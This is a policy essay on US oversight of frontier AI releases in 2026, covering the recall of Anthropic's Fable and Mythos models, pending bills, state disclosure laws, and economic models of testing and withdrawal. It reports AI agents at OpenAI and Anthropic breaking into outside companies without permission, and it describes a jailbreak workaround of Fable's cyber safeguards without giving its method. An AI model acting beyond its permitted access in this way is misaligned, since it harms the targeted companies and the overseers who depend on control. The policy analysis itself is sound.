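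Anthropic acknowledged that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. These criteria would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. But the first is flawed because the same jailbreak will score lower as ordinary models improve, even if it would do just as much damage to a hospital. The FDA's 510(k) route, which compares a medical device with an older one, can let standards drift in a similar way.

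### Whether the order was justified

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. By the administration's account, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. That would have been serious, because anyone with a Fable subscription could have used abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this and told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment.

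Anthropic says the bypass only led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also says government researchers agreed that its old and new safeguards were both extremely strong. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix a problem and that its executives were not hard to reach.

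The central disagreement is over how much the bypass unlocked, which a published test could have settled. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but it named the models it used, so anyone with Amazon's report can check its comparison. The government has not published anything comparable. If Anthropic is right, the order prevented very little, because attackers could have used models that stayed on sale.

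Officials could not be sure of that on 12 June. A halt of a few days to find out how far the bypass went would have been reasonable, since the possible damage was large and Anthropic could easily turn the model back on. An eighteen-day halt is harder to defend, and the shutdown of Mythos 5 is too. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to partners it had vetted, so a way around Fable's safeguards was little reason to withdraw it. Semafor reports a separate worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A letter naming that partner would have dealt with the problem and been a much more ordinary use of the law.

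The secrecy also encouraged suspicion about motives. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. Some critics blamed Anthropic instead. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, wrote that "one reaps what one sows" and that Amodei's warnings about AI had brought this on the company.

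### What the withdrawal cost

Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Most of them probably lost little from the withdrawal, since Fable had been on sale for only three days and the company's other models still worked. People who used Mythos to find flaws in important systems lost more, because each week without it left those flaws open longer. These users included allied governments, which had no part in the dispute.

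Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that on 5 June Trump signed a memorandum to prevent any company from cutting off an AI system that American national security staff depend on. A week later, his administration made Anthropic cut off allies in the same way. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". If other governments now turn to less capable models that Washington cannot switch off, their defences will be weaker long after Fable's return.

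The episode also changed how competitors release their models. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It released the model to the public on 9 July. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step, and Axios reports that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. Google gave the government early access to one of its models later that month. The order of 2 June did not require either company to take these steps.

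### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration presented its voluntary framework to the companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that those at the meeting agreed to it, but the government does not plan to publish it. The public and much of the industry therefore do not know which models it covers, what the threshold is or who the trusted partners are. Some smaller developers are unhappy about this.

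*White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Five Democratic senators also complained about opaque standards in a letter on the day of the meeting, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026).

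Some secrecy is sensible, because a published set of cyberattack tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But the government could keep the test questions secret, as school examiners do, and still publish what they cover, the pass mark, the time limit and how to appeal. Publishing those details would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

The framework is also less voluntary than its name suggests. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can restrict a model whose developer stays outside the order's process. Officially, a developer may release a model without asking anyone, but it risks another letter if it does. Rinehart calls the arrangement "an ad hoc licensing regime".

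### The September accord

The most serious known failures over the summer involved AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later admitted that its own models had carried out three similar intrusions. A review shortly before release would not necessarily prevent such incidents, because models can do damage while their developer is still testing them.

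The White House responded with an industry pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that it covers protections against AI accidentally getting into systems, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

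Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". As the companies promised to police themselves, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord could still be useful if the outside evaluators publish their findings, because Congress would then have evidence for a law.

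### What the bills would allow

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace these informal arrangements. They differ most in whether anyone could actually stop a release.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, S.5061, would require a developer to give the NSA a covered model, and everything needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. Otherwise, the developer would have to pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on sale without the NSA's guidance. A new board at the government's standards institute would write the tests. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) stresses that the developer would not need approval and could ignore the NSA's advice. The developer could also release the model after 21 days even if the tests were unfinished.

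In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers to publish safety reports before releasing new frontier models and to submit to audits by government-licensed private bodies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the penalty would be $1 million per violation and that some in the industry dislike the audits. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in the draft.

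Senate negotiators went further. Under their plan, developers would owe the public a duty of care, and the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the government could also stop a release. Courts usually apply the familiar legal standard of "reasonable steps" after an accident, when there is evidence about what went wrong. An official applying it before release would have much less evidence.

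Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar an advanced system from the market until its developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

| | Who could hold back a release | For how long | On what test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, since developers volunteer | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | A classified measure of cyber capability |
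| Warner | Nobody, but the NSA must have access first | 21 days | Tests written by a new federal board |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Nobody, once the developer has published its safety report | No fixed period | The developer's report, and outside audits |
| Senate negotiators | The federal government | Not made public | Whether the developer has taken reasonable steps |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | The federal government | Until the developer joins the programme | Participation, with no pass mark |

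None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who thought the Senate plan was the only one with a chance before 2027. Less than three weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote that month, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat offered a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

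### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei has asked for stronger rules over time. In 2025 he wanted Congress to require developers to disclose how they test powerful models and to publish their plans for reducing risk, Biometric Update reported. On 10 June 2026, two days before the export order, he called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. After the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts".

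His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extends the idea to models still in development. Besides the 60-to-90-day wait, it proposes placing evaluators inside the companies and letting the government block risky training. This fits the evidence from the summer better than his June plan, because several of the worst incidents happened before release.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by burdening smaller rivals. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new company can, and it would probably help write the tests. But Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier developers, and a compulsory wait most hurts whichever developer is ahead, often Anthropic, by giving the others time to catch up. A rule designed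 to protect the leader would be unlikely to require such a wait.

Capture is at least as likely under the present arrangements. Only select companies know what the August framework contains, and the government and developers jointly choose which firms get early access to the best models. Leading companies have also proposed an industry body to oversee safety standards, modelled on the one that American stockbrokers run for themselves. King & Spalding notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies. A small company could challenge a public law with published tests more easily than any of these arrangements.

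### State laws that rely on disclosure

The states have chosen a more open approach with much weaker powers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It was due to take effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final agreement dropped that ban.

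Neither state could have withdrawn Fable under these laws, which permit release by default. Officials mostly act when a company breaks its own published rules or hides an incident. However, outsiders can compare those rules with what the company did, which nobody could do with the federal standard in June. The state laws would provide useful evidence for whoever eventually writes a federal test.

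The future of state AI laws is uncertain. Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge them, and the Senate plan would override them. The House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). A coalition of advocacy groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate in September to set a national minimum and let states go beyond it. Giving up public incident reports for a federal review that the public cannot see would be a poor trade, though a single federal law with the same reporting duties would spare companies from following several slightly different state laws.

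### Requiring approval before the tests exist

Some politicians want AI models to need approval, as drugs and airliners do. Hassett made the comparison with drugs in May. In September Representative Ro Khanna called for certification of new models and a new federal agency, and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In their letter, the advocacy groups ask for binding standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits. They argue that companies have repeatedly failed to police themselves, so the public should not depend on rules that companies can change.

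Opponents answer that a regulator cannot certify a model as safe without a way to measure safety. In the Fable case, Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, nearly all new frontier models would have to stay off the market. Requiring perfect safeguards would be a permanent ban, while requiring "good enough" safeguards would leave the decision to whichever official was in charge.

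The history of drug approval partly supports both sides. In 1962 Congress required proof that drugs worked, but the FDA did not specify what an adequate trial had to contain until 1970, so a government can require approval before it has a detailed test. But reviewers already had clinical trials to examine. The law also gave them a deadline, made them decide on stated grounds and let the company ask for a hearing. Frances Kelsey had to tell thalidomide's maker exactly what was missing from its application, whereas the letter Anthropic received did not specify the government's concern.

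Aircraft certification is a less helpful comparison. Inspectors can certify a wing because engineers have spent a century learning how wings break. An AI model can show new abilities when a user phrases a request differently, so a certificate would have to cover uses that its developer has not thought of.

Warner's bill would let testing begin even if the tests are not ready. The NSA would examine every covered model and use the results to improve its methods, while developers could still release on schedule. But if officials found a serious danger, the bill would give them no power to delay the release. They would then be tempted to send another export letter, and the developer would again have to guess what would satisfy them. A limited power to delay, with written reasons, a fixed end date and a quick appeal to a court, would be safer for the public than advice alone and fairer to developers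 than the procedure used in June.

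## What economic models say about waiting, testing and allowing

Senator Warner's bill would have officials study an AI model while its release goes ahead. That makes sense only if they learn something in time and someone can still act on it. Economists quantify these conditions as the rate at which evidence arrives before and after a product enters the market, and the cost of undoing a decision. Most of the models below also let the regulator change its mind after entry, unlike the drug-trial calculation and RAND's model of driverless cars.

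### When entry is the only way to find out

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) starts from company mergers. In 2014, American and European authorities let Facebook buy WhatsApp for $19 billion. The European Commission wrongly thought the companies would find it too hard to match their users' accounts, and later fined Facebook for giving it inaccurate information. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020 to reverse the deal and lost in November 2025.

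The model has two periods. Before the first, the regulator blocks the activity or allows it. If it allows it, everyone learns θ, the activity's net benefit to society per period. The regulator can then leave it in place for a second period, n times as long as the first, or undo it at a cost of k. Undoing is worthwhile only if the harm still to come exceeds k, so a mildly harmful activity stays. The expected value of allowing entry is

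W = E[θ] + n × P(θ ≥ −k/n) × E[θ | θ ≥ −k/n] − k × P(θ < −k/n)

The first term is the average effect in the first period, when nobody yet knows θ. The second is the later benefit from whatever stays, and the third is the cost of undoing the rest.

The regulator should block entry only if the average effect is negative and k is above a threshold. The threshold rises when the second period is longer, and when the effects become more uncertain but their average stays the same. Greater uncertainty is therefore a reason to allow more, which is nearly the opposite of the precautionary principle. This is because withdrawal cuts off the worst outcomes while the best ones continue, so the result holds only as long as withdrawal works.

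Some firms respond to the threat of withdrawal by behaving better. Others make withdrawal more expensive, as Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest Facebook did by integrating WhatsApp with its other services. A firm may also decide not to launch. In their numerical example, a one-in-six chance of a costly reversal deters a firm from an activity that would benefit society on average. The regulator could prevent this by compensating the firm for a reversal, or by promising not to review the activity again. Such a promise seems a poor remedy for AI, because it gives up the power to reverse the decision, which justified early entry.

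The models also include approval with conditions, which is similar to refusal if the conditions prevent anyone from learning θ. The FAA's early drone exemptions were a partial example of this.

The weakest assumption is that one period of use perfectly reveals a capability's effects. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for about three years before the Michigan study found that it performed poorly.

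### How much testing to require first

In the merger model, nobody can learn anything before entry. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) allows testing before entry and further learning afterwards. A product is either good or bad, and noisy evidence about its quality arrives continuously. Testing before entry costs money. Evidence after entry is free, but a bad product does harm while the evidence accumulates.

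In the model, the best policy for society sets three thresholds for confidence that the product is good. The firm should abandon the project below the lowest, launch above the highest, and withdraw a launched product if confidence falls below the middle one. A product can therefore be too doubtful to launch but good enough to keep on sale. This gap arises partly because withdrawal in the model is final, so a doubtful product cannot go back for more tests. In practice withdrawal can be temporary, as when Claude Fable 5 went back on sale after 18 days, so a regulator that can suspend a product briefly should be readier to do so than the model implies.

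Left alone, the firm in this model would launch at once and never withdraw, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Henry and colleagues compare liability for harm, compulsory withdrawal, and a system in which an agency controls both approval and withdrawal. The best choice depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm:

- If the firm captures all the benefit, making it pay for all the harm is enough. Its interests then match society's.
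- If others receive a modest share, the regulator should set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal, and use some liability to discourage excessive testing of poor prospects.
- If others receive a large share, the firm has too little reason to do the research. The regulator should drop liability and make both standards more lenient than would otherwise be ideal.

The last result would support protecting makers of very beneficial, FDA-approved drugs from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court refused drug makers that protection in 2009, a year after granting it to makers of approved medical devices.

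However, the model assumes that every test result is public, so it leaves out perhaps the best reason for letting patients sue, which is that companies may withhold information. Henry and colleagues observe that drug companies rarely face liability unless they have done so, as Merck did with evidence about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. The model also assumes that withdrawal costs nothing and that the regulator wants only what is best for society. Henry and colleagues regard the FAA's practice of delegating certification to aircraft makers as consistent with their case for lenient approval, but the Boeing 737 Max crashes are a reason to doubt that the practice is a good one to follow.

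### Limits on scale

A developer usually knows more than the regulator, and the regulator may not know what the developer could find out. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for the rule that does best in the worst case, whatever the developer learns and however fast. In the model, the developer chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology and cannot reverse what it has done. It always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure.

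The best rule is a fixed fee followed by a hard cap. Below the cap, the firm pays nothing extra for going further, so the fee does not affect its decision to stop. If bad news makes the firm stop, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too. At the cap, the firm must stop however confident it is.

The cap protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each month without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, so it continues even though its confidence is still too low to justify the risk to society. They show that without a cap, or a tax that rises steeply enough to act like one, the possible loss to society can be unlimited. If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the cap as its beliefs change.

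They compare the rule to a regulatory sandbox. The comparison implies that Utah should let Doctronic treat more patients when the state's own evidence improves, not when the company's doctors report that they agree with its software.

The hard part is deciding where to put the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo put it where the combined gain to the firm and the public would be greatest if nobody ever learned more. Calculating that point requires a starting probability that the technology is safe, and they assume that both sides agree on one.

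### Limits on speed

People also learn by waiting. A side effect may take years to appear no matter how many people use a product, and researchers may discover a danger without wider deployment. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes learning from both use and waiting. In the model, expanding use brings evidence sooner but cannot be reversed, while waiting postpones the benefits.

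Here the rule that performs best in the worst case is a cap that the regulator resets each period as evidence arrives. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology itself, given what it knows, and lets the firm go up to that point. The firm can go more slowly if it has private reasons for caution. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models is a simple speed limit, but it depends on elapsed time rather than evidence.

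Among rules with the same worst-case guarantee, this is also the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon later. That is attractive now that the EU has postponed its fixed date for high-risk AI and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. But the proof assumes a regulator whose aims match society's, so it doesn't cover a regulator swayed by lobbying or a company that regulates itself.

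The weakest assumption is that someone can measure the scale of a technology and stop the firm at any chosen point. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. For AI, even the unit of scale is unclear. Bengio and colleagues point out that the computing power used in training is an incomplete measure, and a limit on customers would not cover a developer's own use of its models.

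They also wrote in June 2026 that, with hindsight, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. In their earlier paper, they had warned against relying on this kind of evidence. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company.

### Who looks for the harm

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator who can act only after launch. Before launch, the firm divides limited resources between finishing the product and investigating whether it is harmful, so more investigation lowers the chance of finishing. After launch, the regulator can investigate, fine the firm if it has proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof.

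Whoever can investigate at lower cost should do most of the investigating. But any combination of fines, bans and budgets that makes the regulator act efficiently also removes the firm's reason to investigate. If the expected harm is modest, an unexamined product stays on sale, so finding harm brings the firm nothing except fines. If the expected harm is large, an efficient regulator bans an unexamined product. The firm could keep it on sale by showing that the harm is tolerable, but the fines needed to keep the regulator investigating properly would then take all the firm's profit.

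A government can make firms investigate their products by threatening to ban those without proof of safety, while keeping fines below profits. This distorts the regulator's decisions, so it is worthwhile only for dangerous products. In one set of simulations, a product is worth 2 to society before counting harm, and half of that is profit. Making the firm investigate becomes worthwhile once the expected harm reaches about 1.65, and the firm then spends 38 percent of its resources on the investigation.

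Competition can make firms less careful. In another simulation, a firm without rivals spends 47.5 percent of its resources looking for harm. Two firms competing for the same market spend nothing on it if winning depends mostly on resources. If luck matters much more, each spends about 29 percent, and the chance that at least one of them finds the harm is slightly higher than with a single firm. Competition among frontier AI developers may be closer to the case where winning depends mostly on resources.

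Figueroa and colleagues conclude that making firms bear the full burden of proof before launch is inefficient, because it leaves no room for the regulator to investigate. But they assume in their main model that the product does no harm and earns no profit while the regulator investigates. This is the model's weakest assumption, since harm during the investigation is the main objection to allowing a product before investigating it.

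### A worked example

Suppose a new capability would be useful for five years. There is an 80% chance that it is safe and brings society a benefit of 10 a year at full scale, and a 20% chance that it is harmful and costs society 50 a year. The units could be millions of dollars, and a benefit in year five counts as much as one in year one.

While nobody knows whether the product is harmful, a year of full use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 on average. Once people know, and a harmful product is taken off the market, each year is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. A pilot at a tenth of full scale is worth −0.2 in its first year.

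| Choice | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full entry, which reveals the type after a year; clean withdrawal | −2 + 4 × 8 | 30 |
| One-year pilot that reveals as much; clean withdrawal | −0.2 + 4 × 8 | 31.8 |
| Two years of study without use, which settles the question | 3 × 8 | 24 |
| Permanent refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Full entry, no withdrawal possible | 5 × (−2) | −10 |
| Pilot that reveals as much, no withdrawal possible | −0.2 + 4 × (8 − 1) | 27.8 |
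| Pilot that catches a harmful type one time in ten, then full entry that reveals it after a year; clean withdrawal | −0.2 + (8 − 9) + 3 × 8 | 22.8 |

In the pilot without withdrawal, a harmful product stays in use at a tenth of full scale, so the expected harm in each later year is 0.2 × 5 = 1. In the last row, the pilot misses nine harmful products in ten, so the expected harm in the second year is 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9.

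Full entry with clean withdrawal gains 30 on average, so it is better than refusing, even though a single year of full use loses 2 on average. This is because the bad outcome lasts for one year and the good one for five. The pilot does slightly better because it avoids nine-tenths of the first-year harm, worth 9, and gives up nine-tenths of the first-year benefit, worth 7.2.

The pilot that catches little is worse than either full entry or study. It gives up the same 7.2 of benefit but prevents no harm overall. Expected harm is 1 during the pilot and 9 in the following year, for a total of 10, the same as under immediate full entry.

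### Which facts decide the ranking

The cost of withdrawal matters most for full entry. If withdrawal costs k, full entry is worth 30 − 0.2k. It becomes a worse choice than two years of study once k exceeds 30, and worse than permanent refusal once k exceeds 150, which is Ottaviani and Wickelgren's threshold in this example. When k is 200, withdrawal costs as much as the harm it would prevent over the remaining four years, and full entry is worth −10, as shown in the table.

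The time that full use takes to reveal the harm matters as much. If this takes m years, full entry with clean withdrawal is worth 40 − 10m. That is 20 at two years, less than the two-year study, and 10 at three years, as with Epic's sepsis model. Faster study would also change the ranking of the options. A laboratory that could settle the question in one year would be worth 32, slightly more than the good pilot.

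The value of a pilot with clean withdrawal is 21.8 + 10d, where d is the probability that the pilot catches a harmful product. The pilot therefore beats study if d is above 0.22 and immediate full entry if d is above 0.82. For a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, d would be about 0.22 with Doctronic's first 250 patients, so the pilot would only tie with study. With 1,250 patients, d would be 0.71, still too low to beat full entry.

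A clean result from a poor pilot can also mislead. If the pilot detects only one in ten harmful products, passing it raises the probability that a product is safe from 80 to just 81.6 percent. If nobody could withdraw the product later, society would still expect to lose about 1 for each year of full use. But a firm that bears only four-fifths of the harm would go from expecting to break even to expecting a gain of 0.8 a year, which is an example of weak optimism.

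Default-permit does well when a capability is easy to withdraw and its use reveals harm quickly. If withdrawal is impossible, the choice is between study and a pilot, and it depends on how much the pilot can reveal. Permanent refusal is best only when every other option does more harm than good on average, which requires harm that neither study nor a pilot can detect in time.

### Where the example breaks down

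The first problem is that the best choice depends on the probability of harm, which is uncertain. If that probability is h instead of 0.2, and withdrawal is clean, full entry is worth 50 − 100h, the good pilot 41 − 46h, and study 30 − 30h. Full entry is best when h is below about 17 percent, the pilot from there to about 69 percent, and study above that. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which experts' estimates of extreme risks from AI differed about a hundredfold between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If one group put h at 0.5 percent and another at 50 percent, the first would choose full entry and the second the pilot.

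A regulator who cannot settle that argument still has a reason to choose the pilot. Choosing it over full entry loses 8.7 if the optimists are right, while choosing full entry over the pilot loses 18 if the pessimists are right. This difference supports conditional entry better than the narrow lead of 31.8 over 30 does, but only if the pilot reveals the type.

A catastrophic loss can change which option is best. Suppose a harmful product causes a loss of 1,000 in its first year and is then withdrawn. Full entry is then worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −160. The pilot is worth 12.8 if it causes a tenth of the damage, so two years of study, still worth 24, is now the best choice. But limiting the pilot to a tenth of the users may not reduce the damage that much, because a thief needs only one copy of an AI model and a pathogen can spread from one laboratory. If the pilot can cause the whole loss,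 it is worth −167.2, slightly worse than full entry. The study may not be safe either, as the intrusions during AI testing in 2026 showed.

Averages are also a doubtful guide when the loss could be extinction, because no later benefit can make up for it. But treating that loss as infinite would forbid anything with any chance of causing it, including technologies that might prevent a different catastrophe, so someone still has to decide which probabilities are small enough to accept.

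Finally, the example assumes that everyone learns the truth at the scheduled time, but a firm may hide bad news. Figueroa and colleagues expect regulators to investigate and ban more if firms can conceal what they find. Firms might respond by investigating less, or by investigating more to avoid a ban, and it is unclear from the paper which they would do. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a regulator can sometimes infer the truth from a firm's behaviour. For example, a merged company whose costs have really fallen can afford to cut its prices, while one that gained only market power may not find a cut worthwhile. This method fails if the most harmful products are also the most profitable, because their makers then have the most to gain from imitating honest firms.

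Concealment may do more damage to a pilot than to general use. The company often runs the pilot, chooses the reviewers and holds the records, so hiding a few failures could reduce the pilot's value in the example from 31.8 to 22.8. In general use, a hospital or fire department may notice the problem independently, but only if it has access to the evidence and can publish what it finds. If that access cut the time to discovery from three years to one, the value of full entry would rise from 10 to 30.
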